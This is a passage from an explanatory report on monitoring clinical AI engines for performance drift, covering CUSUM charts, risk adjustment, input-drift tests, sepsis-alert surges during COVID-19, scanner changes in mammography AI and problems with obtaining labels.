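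| Flags | 92.5 | 135 | 135.25 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 45 | 90.25 |
| Positive predictive value | 48.6% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Diseased patients missed | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A rise in prevalence calls for more doctors and perhaps an outbreak investigation. In that case the engine is working as before, and switching it off would leave 90 diseased patients a week without a flag. If specificity has fallen, the engine is producing nearly twice as many false alarms and needs repair. The number of flags is not enough to tell these cases apart, but experts can do so by labelling a small sample. Among 30 flagged scans, they should find about 20 diseased patients if prevalence has doubled and about 10 if specificity has fallen.

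Breaking the flags down by ward, age and scanner can help explain a change in the flag rate before any labels arrive. An outbreak should raise the rate on every scanner in the hospital, while a fault in one new machine should raise it only on that machine.

A steady count is weak evidence that the engine is still catching disease. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the expected count would fall only from 92.5 to 87.5. Even at a sensitivity of 50%, the expected count would be 72.5, and the chart would signal in only about one week in five. A rise in prevalence can also hide a fall in sensitivity. If prevalence rose to 6% while sensitivity fell to 76%, the engine would still flag about 93 patients a week, but it would miss 14 patients with the disease instead of 5.

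### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

The weekly chart treats each week separately, so five weeks in a row with 110 flags would not cross its limit, even though such a run would be unlikely to happen by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from case to case. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes the version that hospitals use for deaths after surgery, and the same method works for an engine's flags.

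The analyst first chooses a change worth detecting, for example a rise in the flag rate from 9.25% to 13.5%. Each scan then adds or subtracts points according to how much better the changed rate explains the result than the old rate does. The points are the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

- flagged: ln(0.135 ÷ 0.0925) = +0.378
- not flagged: ln(0.865 ÷ 0.9075) = −0.048

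The running total starts at zero and never goes below it:

new total = max(0, old total + points for this scan)

One flag raises the total by about as much as eight unflagged scans lower it. At baseline there are nearly ten unflagged scans for every flag, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a flag rate of 13.5% there are only about six, and the total climbs by about 9.5 points a week until it crosses the limit. The total can't go below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later bad one. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, point out that this can happen with a simpler chart that adds up the difference between observed and expected events. Because surgeons find the simpler chart much easier to read, the researchers draw it and colour the stretches where a CUSUM chart running in the background has signalled.

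The gain is largest for small, lasting changes. For the same fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the weekly chart would need more than three years on average to signal. A CUSUM chart tuned to that fall, with about one false alarm every six years, would need about 20 weeks. Even a well-tuned chart of flags is therefore slow to detect missed disease, since in those 20 weeks the hospital would miss about 100 more diseased patients than usual.

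### Adjusting for who the patients are

A plain CUSUM chart does not adjust for each patient's risk, so it can signal just because the mix of patients has changed. Steiner and colleagues showed this with 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, against 6.6% overall, and the plain chart signalled that the trainees were unusually good, but they had easier cases. An experienced surgeon's sicker patients triggered a signal on the chart for rising deaths. Both signals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for risk.

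The adjustment gives each patient a separate expected probability, p. For an X-ray engine, p is the chance that a patient of this age and sex would have received a flag during the baseline period. To detect a doubling of the odds of a flag, the points become

- flagged: ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))
- not flagged: −ln(1 + p)

A flag adds 0.66 points for a young outpatient whose expected probability of being flagged is 3%, but only 0.43 for an elderly inpatient whose probability is 30%, because the inpatient's flag is less surprising. An unflagged scan subtracts 0.03 points for the outpatient and 0.26 for the inpatient. A week with unusually many elderly inpatients therefore produces more flags without pushing the total up.

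Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied this method to two commercial chest X-ray engines. For each finding, they ran one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving, adjusting for age and sex. They acknowledge that age and sex may not capture every difference between patients. For example, a patient having a routine check and one in intensive care can have very different chances of disease, even if they are the same age and sex.

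Adjusting for too much is also a risk. If the expected probabilities depend on the scanner, and someone recalculates them after a faulty scanner arrives, the extra false alarms will look normal on the chart. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who rates patients' risks subjectively can similarly inflate the expected deaths and always appear to do better than predicted. A ministry should therefore adjust for differences between patients, keep equipment out of the formula and fix the baseline in advance.

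### Choosing the limit

A CUSUM chart with a low limit detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Statisticians describe this trade-off using the average run length, which is the average number of cases before the chart signals. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change.

Steiner and colleagues set a limit of 4.5, which gave a false alarm about every 9,600 patients. A doubling of the odds of death took about 215 patients to detect. When they used observed minus expected deaths as the points instead, with the same rate of false alarms, detection took 485 patients. This fits statistical theory, which predicts that among charts with equally rare false alarms, the one that uses log-likelihood ratios detects the chosen change fastest.

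The same limit would work poorly for the X-ray engine. The heart centre took about nine years to operate on 9,600 patients, but a hospital with 1,000 scans a week reaches that number in less than ten weeks. For the plain flag chart, a limit of about 8 would produce a false alarm roughly once every seven or eight years and would still detect the rise to 13.5% in less than a week.

A risk-adjusted chart has no simple formula for its limit, so analysts usually find the limit by simulation. They generate thousands of sequences of patients in which the engine behaves as it did at baseline, run the chart on each one, and record how high the total climbs by chance. Luis and colleagues used 5,000 sequences for each finding and chose limits that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

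*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, shows the downside of a higher limit. The tool's developers introduced a shift halfway through each of 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases. A window is one batch of cases, and the delay is an average over the runs in which the chart detected the shift.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Average delay | False alarms |
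|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 |

Doubling the limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but it also led to three more missed shifts and roughly doubled the delay. That looks like a good trade-off for a ministry with few investigators, though seven shifts went undetected even at the lowest limit.

A limit can also become outdated when the mix of patients changes. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that such changes considerably alter the number of false alarms, even with risk adjustment. A hospital that opens a new clinic should run the simulation again, because the clinic may change its patient mix.

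### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

A real surge in alerts shows how hard these counts are to interpret. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, allowing at most one per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

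| Weeks since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In week 1 the number of alerts fell slightly, and only the share of patients with alerts showed that anything was happening. By week 3 the share alone would have exaggerated the change, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the healthier patients were gone. If every absent patient had been one without an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have made up 14% of the smaller number of patients. The actual figure was 21% because staff also had 410 more alerts a day to deal with, an increase of 43%.

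The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), one of whose authors chaired the hospital's AI committee, called the alerts spurious and said the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That change would be concept drift, but the counts cannot confirm it because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They noted that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients who really were deteriorating. But the hospital's routine for responding to an alert assumed bacterial sepsis, so even a correct warning of deterioration might have led to the wrong treatment.

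Later tests showed that the engine had other weaknesses. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an outside validation on 38,455 hospital stays, in which sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the engine ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when researchers used predictions from the whole stay. The figure was 53%, about the same as a coin toss, when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The engine seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Alerts from such an engine can rise simply because doctors are ordering more tests.

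After the pause, the Michigan hospital went back to using the original engine's alerts before it moved to version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so hospitals using the same threshold would have had very different flag rates for reasons unrelated to drift.

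Even the prevalence of sepsis depends on the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits. Sepsis occurred in 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of them, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. A ministry comparing alerts with cases needs to use the same definition for every hospital.

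Switching off alerts can also harm patients if the alerts are helping them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems across 18 studies, though this association can also reflect other improvements in care. A randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals, summarised in pslhub's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), provides stronger evidence. Screening with a simple score, without machine learning, reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days. Both results are reasons to check the accuracy of an alert that fires often before turning it off, although neither shows that Epic's original engine saved lives.

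### When staff agree with the engine more often

Staff responses also provide early evidence. *Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests that if doctors override many flags, they may have noticed that the engine is inaccurate, or the software may be presenting sound results badly. A rise in agreement can also be a bad sign, because it may come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of one's own judgement. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography engine that made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too much.

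Suppose doctors at one hospital used to accept 50% of the X-ray engine's flags as real disease and now accept 90%. If the engine has not changed, only 45 of its 92.5 weekly flags are correct. Doctors are accepting about 83, so they wrongly diagnose at least 38 healthy patients a week. But if an update has raised the engine's specificity to 99.5%, it now produces about 50 flags a week, of which 90% are correct, and the doctors' trust is justified. In this example, the hospital could use the flag count to distinguish the two cases, because the count falls by almost half only if the engine has improved, but it needs labels when the count stays the same.

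Luis and colleagues tracked readers' agreement with the engines over ten sessions in three months and found that it rose at one of their two hospitals. They say they cannot tell, without the correct answers, whether those readers had learned when to trust the engines or had stopped checking them. Readers could accept a result only if they agreed with every finding in it, so an engine that lists more findings will tend to be accepted less often. A ministry should therefore follow each engine's trend separately and avoid ranking engines by acceptance.

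Over-reliance can also distort the labels. Common definitions of sepsis count patients who received antibiotics and a culture test, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert then looks correct because the doctor followed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this problem and found that sepsis rates had not changed after hospitals adopted version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. But every hospital in their study had already been using the older alerts, so the comparison could not show how much the older alerts had changed doctors' behaviour.

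A hospital can test for automation bias by having doctors read a random sample of scans before they see the engine's answer. If they agree with 50% of flags when reading alone and 90% when the flag is on the screen, the display is changing their decisions. The sample has to be random because the cases that staff choose to challenge are the ones they already doubt. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians, in random audits, disagree with an AI system that grades another AI's work. A hospital could use the same chart for its blind readings, and review both the engine and the mix of cases when disagreement rises.

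## How is a change in the input data detected, and when does it matter?

Confidence scores and decision counts come from the engine's output, so they can show that something has changed but not what. The incoming data can often reveal the cause, such as a new scanner or an older group of patients. Many statistical tests compare incoming data with a baseline, and several detect large changes reliably. It is harder to tell which of those changes affect the engine's accuracy.

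### Missing and impossible values

The simplest check needs no statistics. The hospital lists the fields the engine requires and the valid range for each, and a program counts the cases that don't comply, such as those with a blank image, a missing age or a patient aged 212. Google's mammography engine uses rules of this kind to exclude images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, examinations with a missing view and women with breast implants, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

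These checks work well for sudden faults. If a laboratory switches its glucose results from one unit to another, a normal value drops from 90 to 5, and a range check detects it the same day. The check misses any change that keeps values within the permitted range. For example, it would miss a rise in the average age of a hospital's patients from 50 to 65, because each patient's age would still be plausible.

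In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) say that staff can set aside a single strange image and keep using the engine, but should investigate the engine itself when the input data drifts.

### Testing one variable at a time

The population stability index compares the share of cases in each band of a variable, such as age, with the share at baseline:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

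Suppose the patients at one hospital in the X-ray example fall into three age bands: under 50, 50 to 69, and 70 or over. Their shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is then

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

This is below the usual alarm level of 0.1, which comes from credit scoring. Lenders use the index to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built their scoring model. Their rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. Neither threshold is based on harm to patients. If the disease affects 2% of the youngest band, 5% of the middle one and 12.5% of the oldest, the change in ages raises the average prevalence from 5% to 6.05%. The hospital then sees about 60 diseased patients a week instead of 50, without triggering an alarm.

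The fixed level also ignores the number of patients. When nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average index of about

(number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ baseline cases + 1 ÷ new cases)

With three bands, 10,000 baseline scans and 1,000 new ones, the index would average 0.002 by chance, so a value of 0.063 is far too large to be chance. With ten bands and only 100 new scans, the average would be 0.09, and the index would pass 0.1 by chance in more than a third of weeks. An alarm threshold of 0.1 would therefore miss a real change at a large hospital and cause frequent false alarms at a small clinic.

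The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does without bands. For every possible age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the two periods and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

In the example, the gap is at least 10 percentage points, because the share of patients under 50 fell from 50% to 40%. The test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. The gap needed to reach that level shrinks as the number of scans grows:

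| Scans in each period | Smallest significant gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 |
| 250 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 |

A hospital with 250 scans a week would miss the 10-point change in ages. A ministry that pooled a week's scans from all 20 hospitals would detect a gap of 1.4 points, which is probably too small to matter. A chart should therefore show the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

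The test is also poor at detecting changes at the extremes of a distribution. When rare events are critical, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which detects such changes more easily. For categorical data such as sex or scanner make, the usual choice is the chi-square test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected from the baseline.

A hospital that runs 40 such tests a week, one for each variable, at the 5% level should expect two false signals a week. It can divide the 5% by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction, but this makes each test less sensitive. Tests on single variables also miss changes in how the variables combine. If a hospital moved its older patients from scanner A to scanner B and the same number of younger patients from B to A, the overall mix of ages and the number of patients on each scanner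 would stay the same.

### Testing whole images

An X-ray contains millions of brightness values, too many to test separately. Monitors instead use a neural network to convert each image into a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that images that look alike get similar numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of embeddings. A formula called a kernel gives every pair of images a similarity, for example between 0 and 1, and the test combines the averages:

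MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If all three averages are 0.60, the result is zero. If the average similarity between old and new images drops to 0.55, the result is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the program mixes the old and new images, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 999 times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the original result.

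MMD can detect changes in combinations of features, but it does not identify what changed. It also misses anything the embedding leaves out. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) summarised the internal features of two chest X-ray engines in 64 numbers, then changed the features in a direction the summary did not cover. None of their six tests detected the change.

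In another method, the hospital trains a second program to guess whether an image comes from the baseline or the current month, then tests it on images held back from training. If nothing has changed, the program is right about half the time. If it is right on 60% of 1,000 held-back images, the data have almost certainly changed, because chance alone would give a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Staff can often find the cause by looking at the images that the program most confidently identifies as new. But the method needs enough new images for both training and testing, and the program can succeed for a trivial reason, such as a new logo in the corner of every image.

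### Testing the engine's outputs

A hospital can run the same tests on the engine's scores. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) calls this black box shift detection, because it needs no access to the engine's inner workings. These tests do not detect changes in the images that have no effect on the scores. Scores are better for this purpose than yes/no decisions, because a scan's score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the decision to flag it.

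Like flag counts, output tests respond to a rise in prevalence even when nothing else has changed, and they can miss a fall in sensitivity if a rise in prevalence offsets it. They also cannot detect a new disease that the engine scores the same way as a familiar one.

Output tests are necessary because an engine can change while its inputs stay the same. Larsen (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations through two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography engine. Both versions read the same images, so no test on the images could have distinguished them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, the newer version gave the highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening, but the share did not change for interval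 cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

### Experiments on chest X-rays

In early experiments, researchers changed the input data themselves. Soin and colleagues tested CheXstray on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, replaying the 2014 images in date order. Each day the system compared the previous 30 days with a baseline from 2013. It ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-square tests on the engine's scores, on a compressed description of each image and on the information stored with the image, such as the patient's age and the scanner settings. It then combined the results into one figure, giving more weight to the measures that had correlated with the engine's performance.

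The researchers simulated a broken filter by letting in side views, which the engine had not been trained to read. The engine's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85. When they removed the front views altogether, it fell to about 0.75. The combined figure also fell at each step. When they added X-rays of children, the combined figure fell much more steeply than the AUC. These changes were crude, and counting the side views would have been enough to detect the first one.

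The COVID-19 pandemic provided a more realistic test. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, using an engine that checks for 14 findings. They applied MMD to the images and scores together, comparing samples of 500 from different months. After a delay, MMD detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, while the engine's average AUC barely changed.

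The steady average is only partly reassuring. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the engine recognised it. An average over many findings can also stay steady when performance on one of them falls. When the researchers varied the mix of hospital sites, average measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings changed more.

Kore and colleagues also added extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. Their test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before it gave a signal. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they warn that such tests may overlook drift that affects particular groups. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. The test detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images, but did not detect even a 50% increase with 500. A hospital in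 the running example needs four weeks to collect 4,000 scans.

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) used a successor to CheXstray to track the pandemic in 90,581 X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The new system measures the size of a change instead of its p-value. The researchers also ran two p-value methods on the same data, and both repeatedly gave alarms when there was no substantial change.

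The new drift measure rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high. The researchers had set an alarm level of 10 without using the pandemic data. The measure first crossed that level 27 days after Massachusetts declared an emergency on March 10. It took this long because each 30-day window still contained many older scans. A 15-day window shortens the delay but makes the measure noisier.

Merkow and colleagues then compared drift with accuracy. For each finding, they calculated how often the AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its baseline average:

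| Finding | AUC in usual range when drift was low | AUC in usual range when drift was high |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

High drift coincided with unusual performance for most findings, but the performance was not always worse. For example, the engine became better at detecting lung opacity from May 2020. The researchers call high drift a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. "Sensitive" overstates the result for enlarged hearts, since the AUC was outside its usual range in 29% of the low-drift windows. The evidence is also limited to one hospital and one event, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days.

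For enlarged hearts, the information stored with the images suggested a cause. The share of X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back rose from less than 20% to more than 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in those images, which makes them worse for judging its size. A ministry can collect data on beam direction far more easily than image embeddings, and a change in it gives staff something specific to check.

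Separate charts for each department also showed a difference that a single chart for the hospital would have hidden. Drift in the emergency room rose and stayed high. At an outpatient operating room, X-rays became less frequent and then stopped for 50 days, and when they resumed, the images looked much as they had before.

Merkow and colleagues also reset the baseline to images from the last three months of 2020, which brought the drift measure back to its normal range. A hospital should do this only after checking accuracy, because a reset returns the measure to normal whether the change in the images is harmless or has caused a lasting fall in performance.

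### When the scanner changes

A scanner change is easier to interpret than a pandemic, because the patients usually stay much the same. At a breast screening centre in Grampian, Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the maker's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the centre had recalled 5.0%. The maker then calculated a threshold for the site, and the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the mammography machines, on a different date for each.

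An upgrade of the machines' software explained the jumps, which coincided with a change in the version numbers stored in the image files. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so a sudden change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

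Google's engine had a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues found that, in stored images from five UK screening services, it recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older one. They then ran the engine silently, with no effect on care, at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds they had chosen using images from about 2016.

| | Engine's recall rate, first threshold | First human reader | Engine's recall rate, new threshold | First human reader |
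|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The engine ranked the women as well on the live images as on the stored ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both, but with the old threshold it recommended two to three times as many recalls as the first reader. The team changed the thresholds after about two weeks, aiming for a recall rate no more than two points above the first reader's. Service 2 still missed that target by a wide margin.

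Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a way to correct such shifts without labels. Several of them worked for Kheiron, the maker of Mia. They chose a threshold on Hologic images at which sensitivity equalled specificity, then applied the engine to images from three other makes of scanner. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on all three. Sharpening the images to imitate a software update had a similar effect.

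The correction adjusts the new scores until they have the same distribution as the baseline scores. About 250 examinations from a new scanner were enough. Sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, rose from 0.295 to 0.651 on the worst-affected make of scanner. It hardly changed on the other two makes, where the correction only restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

This method assumes that the patients have not changed. If prevalence doubled in the X-ray example, the engine would flag 135 scans a week. The correction would force the number back to 92.5, and some of the 42 or so scans no longer flagged would belong to patients with the disease. The method is safer as a one-off adjustment after a known scanner change than as a process that runs unattended.

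### From a detected change to harm

Badea and colleagues tested whether a detectable change has to affect an engine's answers. They altered the internal features from which two chest X-ray engines calculate their scores, but only in directions that do not affect any score. An MMD test on the features detected the change in all six trials. The same test on the scores detected nothing, and performance did not change, so the change made no difference to any patient.

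The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast. The feature test detected the change in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the features had no effect on the five scores being studied. Both tests gave few false alarms on unaltered images.

Output tests can detect changes that feature tests miss. In further trials with two other engine designs, Badea and colleagues shifted the scores by fixed amounts, using the smallest possible change in the features. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, while the feature test detected none of them. These shifts also made the engines' probabilities less accurate. A hospital that can run both tests should do so and record which one gave the signal.

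Even when performance does fall, the differences that a test finds may not be the cause. *The silent trial* describes an engine for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children, which performed much worse in a trial run alongside normal care than it had in development. The children in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Performance improved only slightly when the researchers gave the engine each child's age and the side of the kidney. The images also looked different, even after the same processing.

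Accuracy can also fall while the inputs and scores stay the same, as happens in pure concept drift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes a related problem called annotation shift, in which two centres label the same image differently, perhaps because they use different grading scales. Since tests of inputs and scores miss pure concept drift, a ministry can log guideline changes and recheck the affected engines after each one.

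### Trying to detect only harmful changes

Badea and colleagues describe several newer methods designed to give a signal only when performance falls. A method by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the engine's error rate, so it needs labels for new cases. One by Amoukou and colleagues needs labels only at the start. It uses labelled baseline cases to train a second model, which predicts the size of the engine's error on each new case. It then tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error, using limits that control the rate of false alarms even when the hospital checks repeatedly.

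The errors are hard to predict. Badea and colleagues built a simplified version of this second method, and their error model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images. The resulting monitor did poorly. They do not treat this as evidence against the original method, which they did not reproduce in full. But the problem is likely to recur, since a model that could reliably spot the engine's mistakes could also be used to correct them.

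A much simpler measure worked better for one kind of harm, a rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true outcome. The researchers predicted this rise from how far the average probabilities had moved from the baseline. They tested the method on an engine and a type of image change that they had left out when fitting it. The average prediction error was 0.0068, less than half the 0.0148 from guessing the average rise every time.

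The same measure did worse than the simple guess at predicting the loss of AUC, with an error 63% larger. The MMD test on the features, which had been no better than guessing for the Brier score, had an error 43% smaller. A ministry therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about wrong probabilities or wrong rankings before it chooses a test.

These results come from artificial image changes and two fairly weak engines. The engines had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The two other designs were slightly better but showed the same gap between detecting a change and detecting harm. None of these results show that a hospital could rely on such a monitor in daily use.

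Input tests are more dependable for deciding when to collect labels, and from which patients. Kore and colleagues give an example in which a hospital checks an engine each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its mix of patients. Suppose the engine is right on 95% of men and 80% of women, so the check gives 93.5% accuracy. If women later make up nine in ten patients, the true accuracy falls to 81.5%, but the monthly check still gives 93.5% until someone notices the change and draws a new sample.

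## How can accuracy be measured when the true diagnosis comes late or never?

A hospital can use confidence, decision counts and input tests to decide when to check an engine's accuracy, but it needs labels to do so. These can come from later diagnoses, cancer registries, radiologists' reports or a second expert reading. Each source has its own delay and errors, and the errors can be larger than the fall in accuracy the hospital wants to detect.

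### Where labels come from

When accuracy is measured by waiting to see which patients turn out to have the disease, the result depends on the length of the wait. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) calculated the sensitivity of Swedish radiologists reading screening mammograms, meaning the share of later-confirmed cancers they had caught. Sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the scan. For the same decisions, it was 73% within 24 months, 54% within 36 and 33% within 48.

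If the follow-up after a scan is short, most of the known cancers are those the radiologists found, so an AI engine compared with the radiologists looks worse than it is. A long follow-up also counts cancers that developed after the scan. Schurz and colleagues consider 36 months the shortest period that does not favour the radiologists. Kelly and colleagues allowed up to 39 months in their British study because women there are screened every three years. A similar check on this month's scans would take more than three years.

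A cancer diagnosed after screening does not prove that anyone made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the scans of 46 women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds and judged that 8 cancers had been missed, 19 had not been visible, and the rest fell in between. Missed cancers are also found sooner in patients who have more tests. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers missed at screening, half of which were found through extra MRI scans for women at high risk. A hospital that offered fewer of these scans would find fewer of its missed cancers that year, so its AI tool would appear more accurate.

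Cancer registries capture diagnoses even when patients move away or go to another hospital. Norway has required doctors to report cancers since 1953, and its registry is 98.8% complete for breast cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*. Local records can be much less complete. Kelly and colleagues found gaps in the databases of British screening services and had to add known cancers to match the national figures. Registries do not shorten the wait for a diagnosis, though, and most countries have nothing comparable for pneumonia or a collapsed lung.

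Radiologists' reports are available within days. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, comparing the AI's results with these reports was fairly common because it is simple, though ten participants did no monitoring. Software can now automate most of this comparison. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, combined fixed rules with a language model to extract findings from 2,923 CT reports on blood clots in the lung. The combination was 99.8% accurate and took 1.0 hour, compared with 32.2 hours for radiologists. Older automated methods mislabelled up to 10% of reports, according to *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*.

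But the 99.8% measures agreement with the text of the report, which may be wrong. The report is especially likely to repeat the engine's errors if the radiologist saw the engine's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. If the engine were compared with reports written this way, many of its errors would count as correct.

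Expert re-reading avoids this if the experts do not see the engine's answer. It is fast, but it can only find disease that is visible on the image. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of tuberculosis screening engines, cites a survey in rural South Africa in which expert radiologists had read the X-rays of 19 of 99 confirmed cases as normal. The choice of label can also change which product looks best. In a study of migrants, one engine ranked highest when judged against laboratory tests and a different one when judged against expert readings.

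### When doctors examine only the flagged patients

Suppose a hospital in the X-ray example does further tests on all 92.5 patients the engine flags in a week and on none of the others. The tests find 45 diseased patients. Because the hospital tested only flagged patients, the engine's sensitivity appears to be 100%, however many diseased patients it missed.

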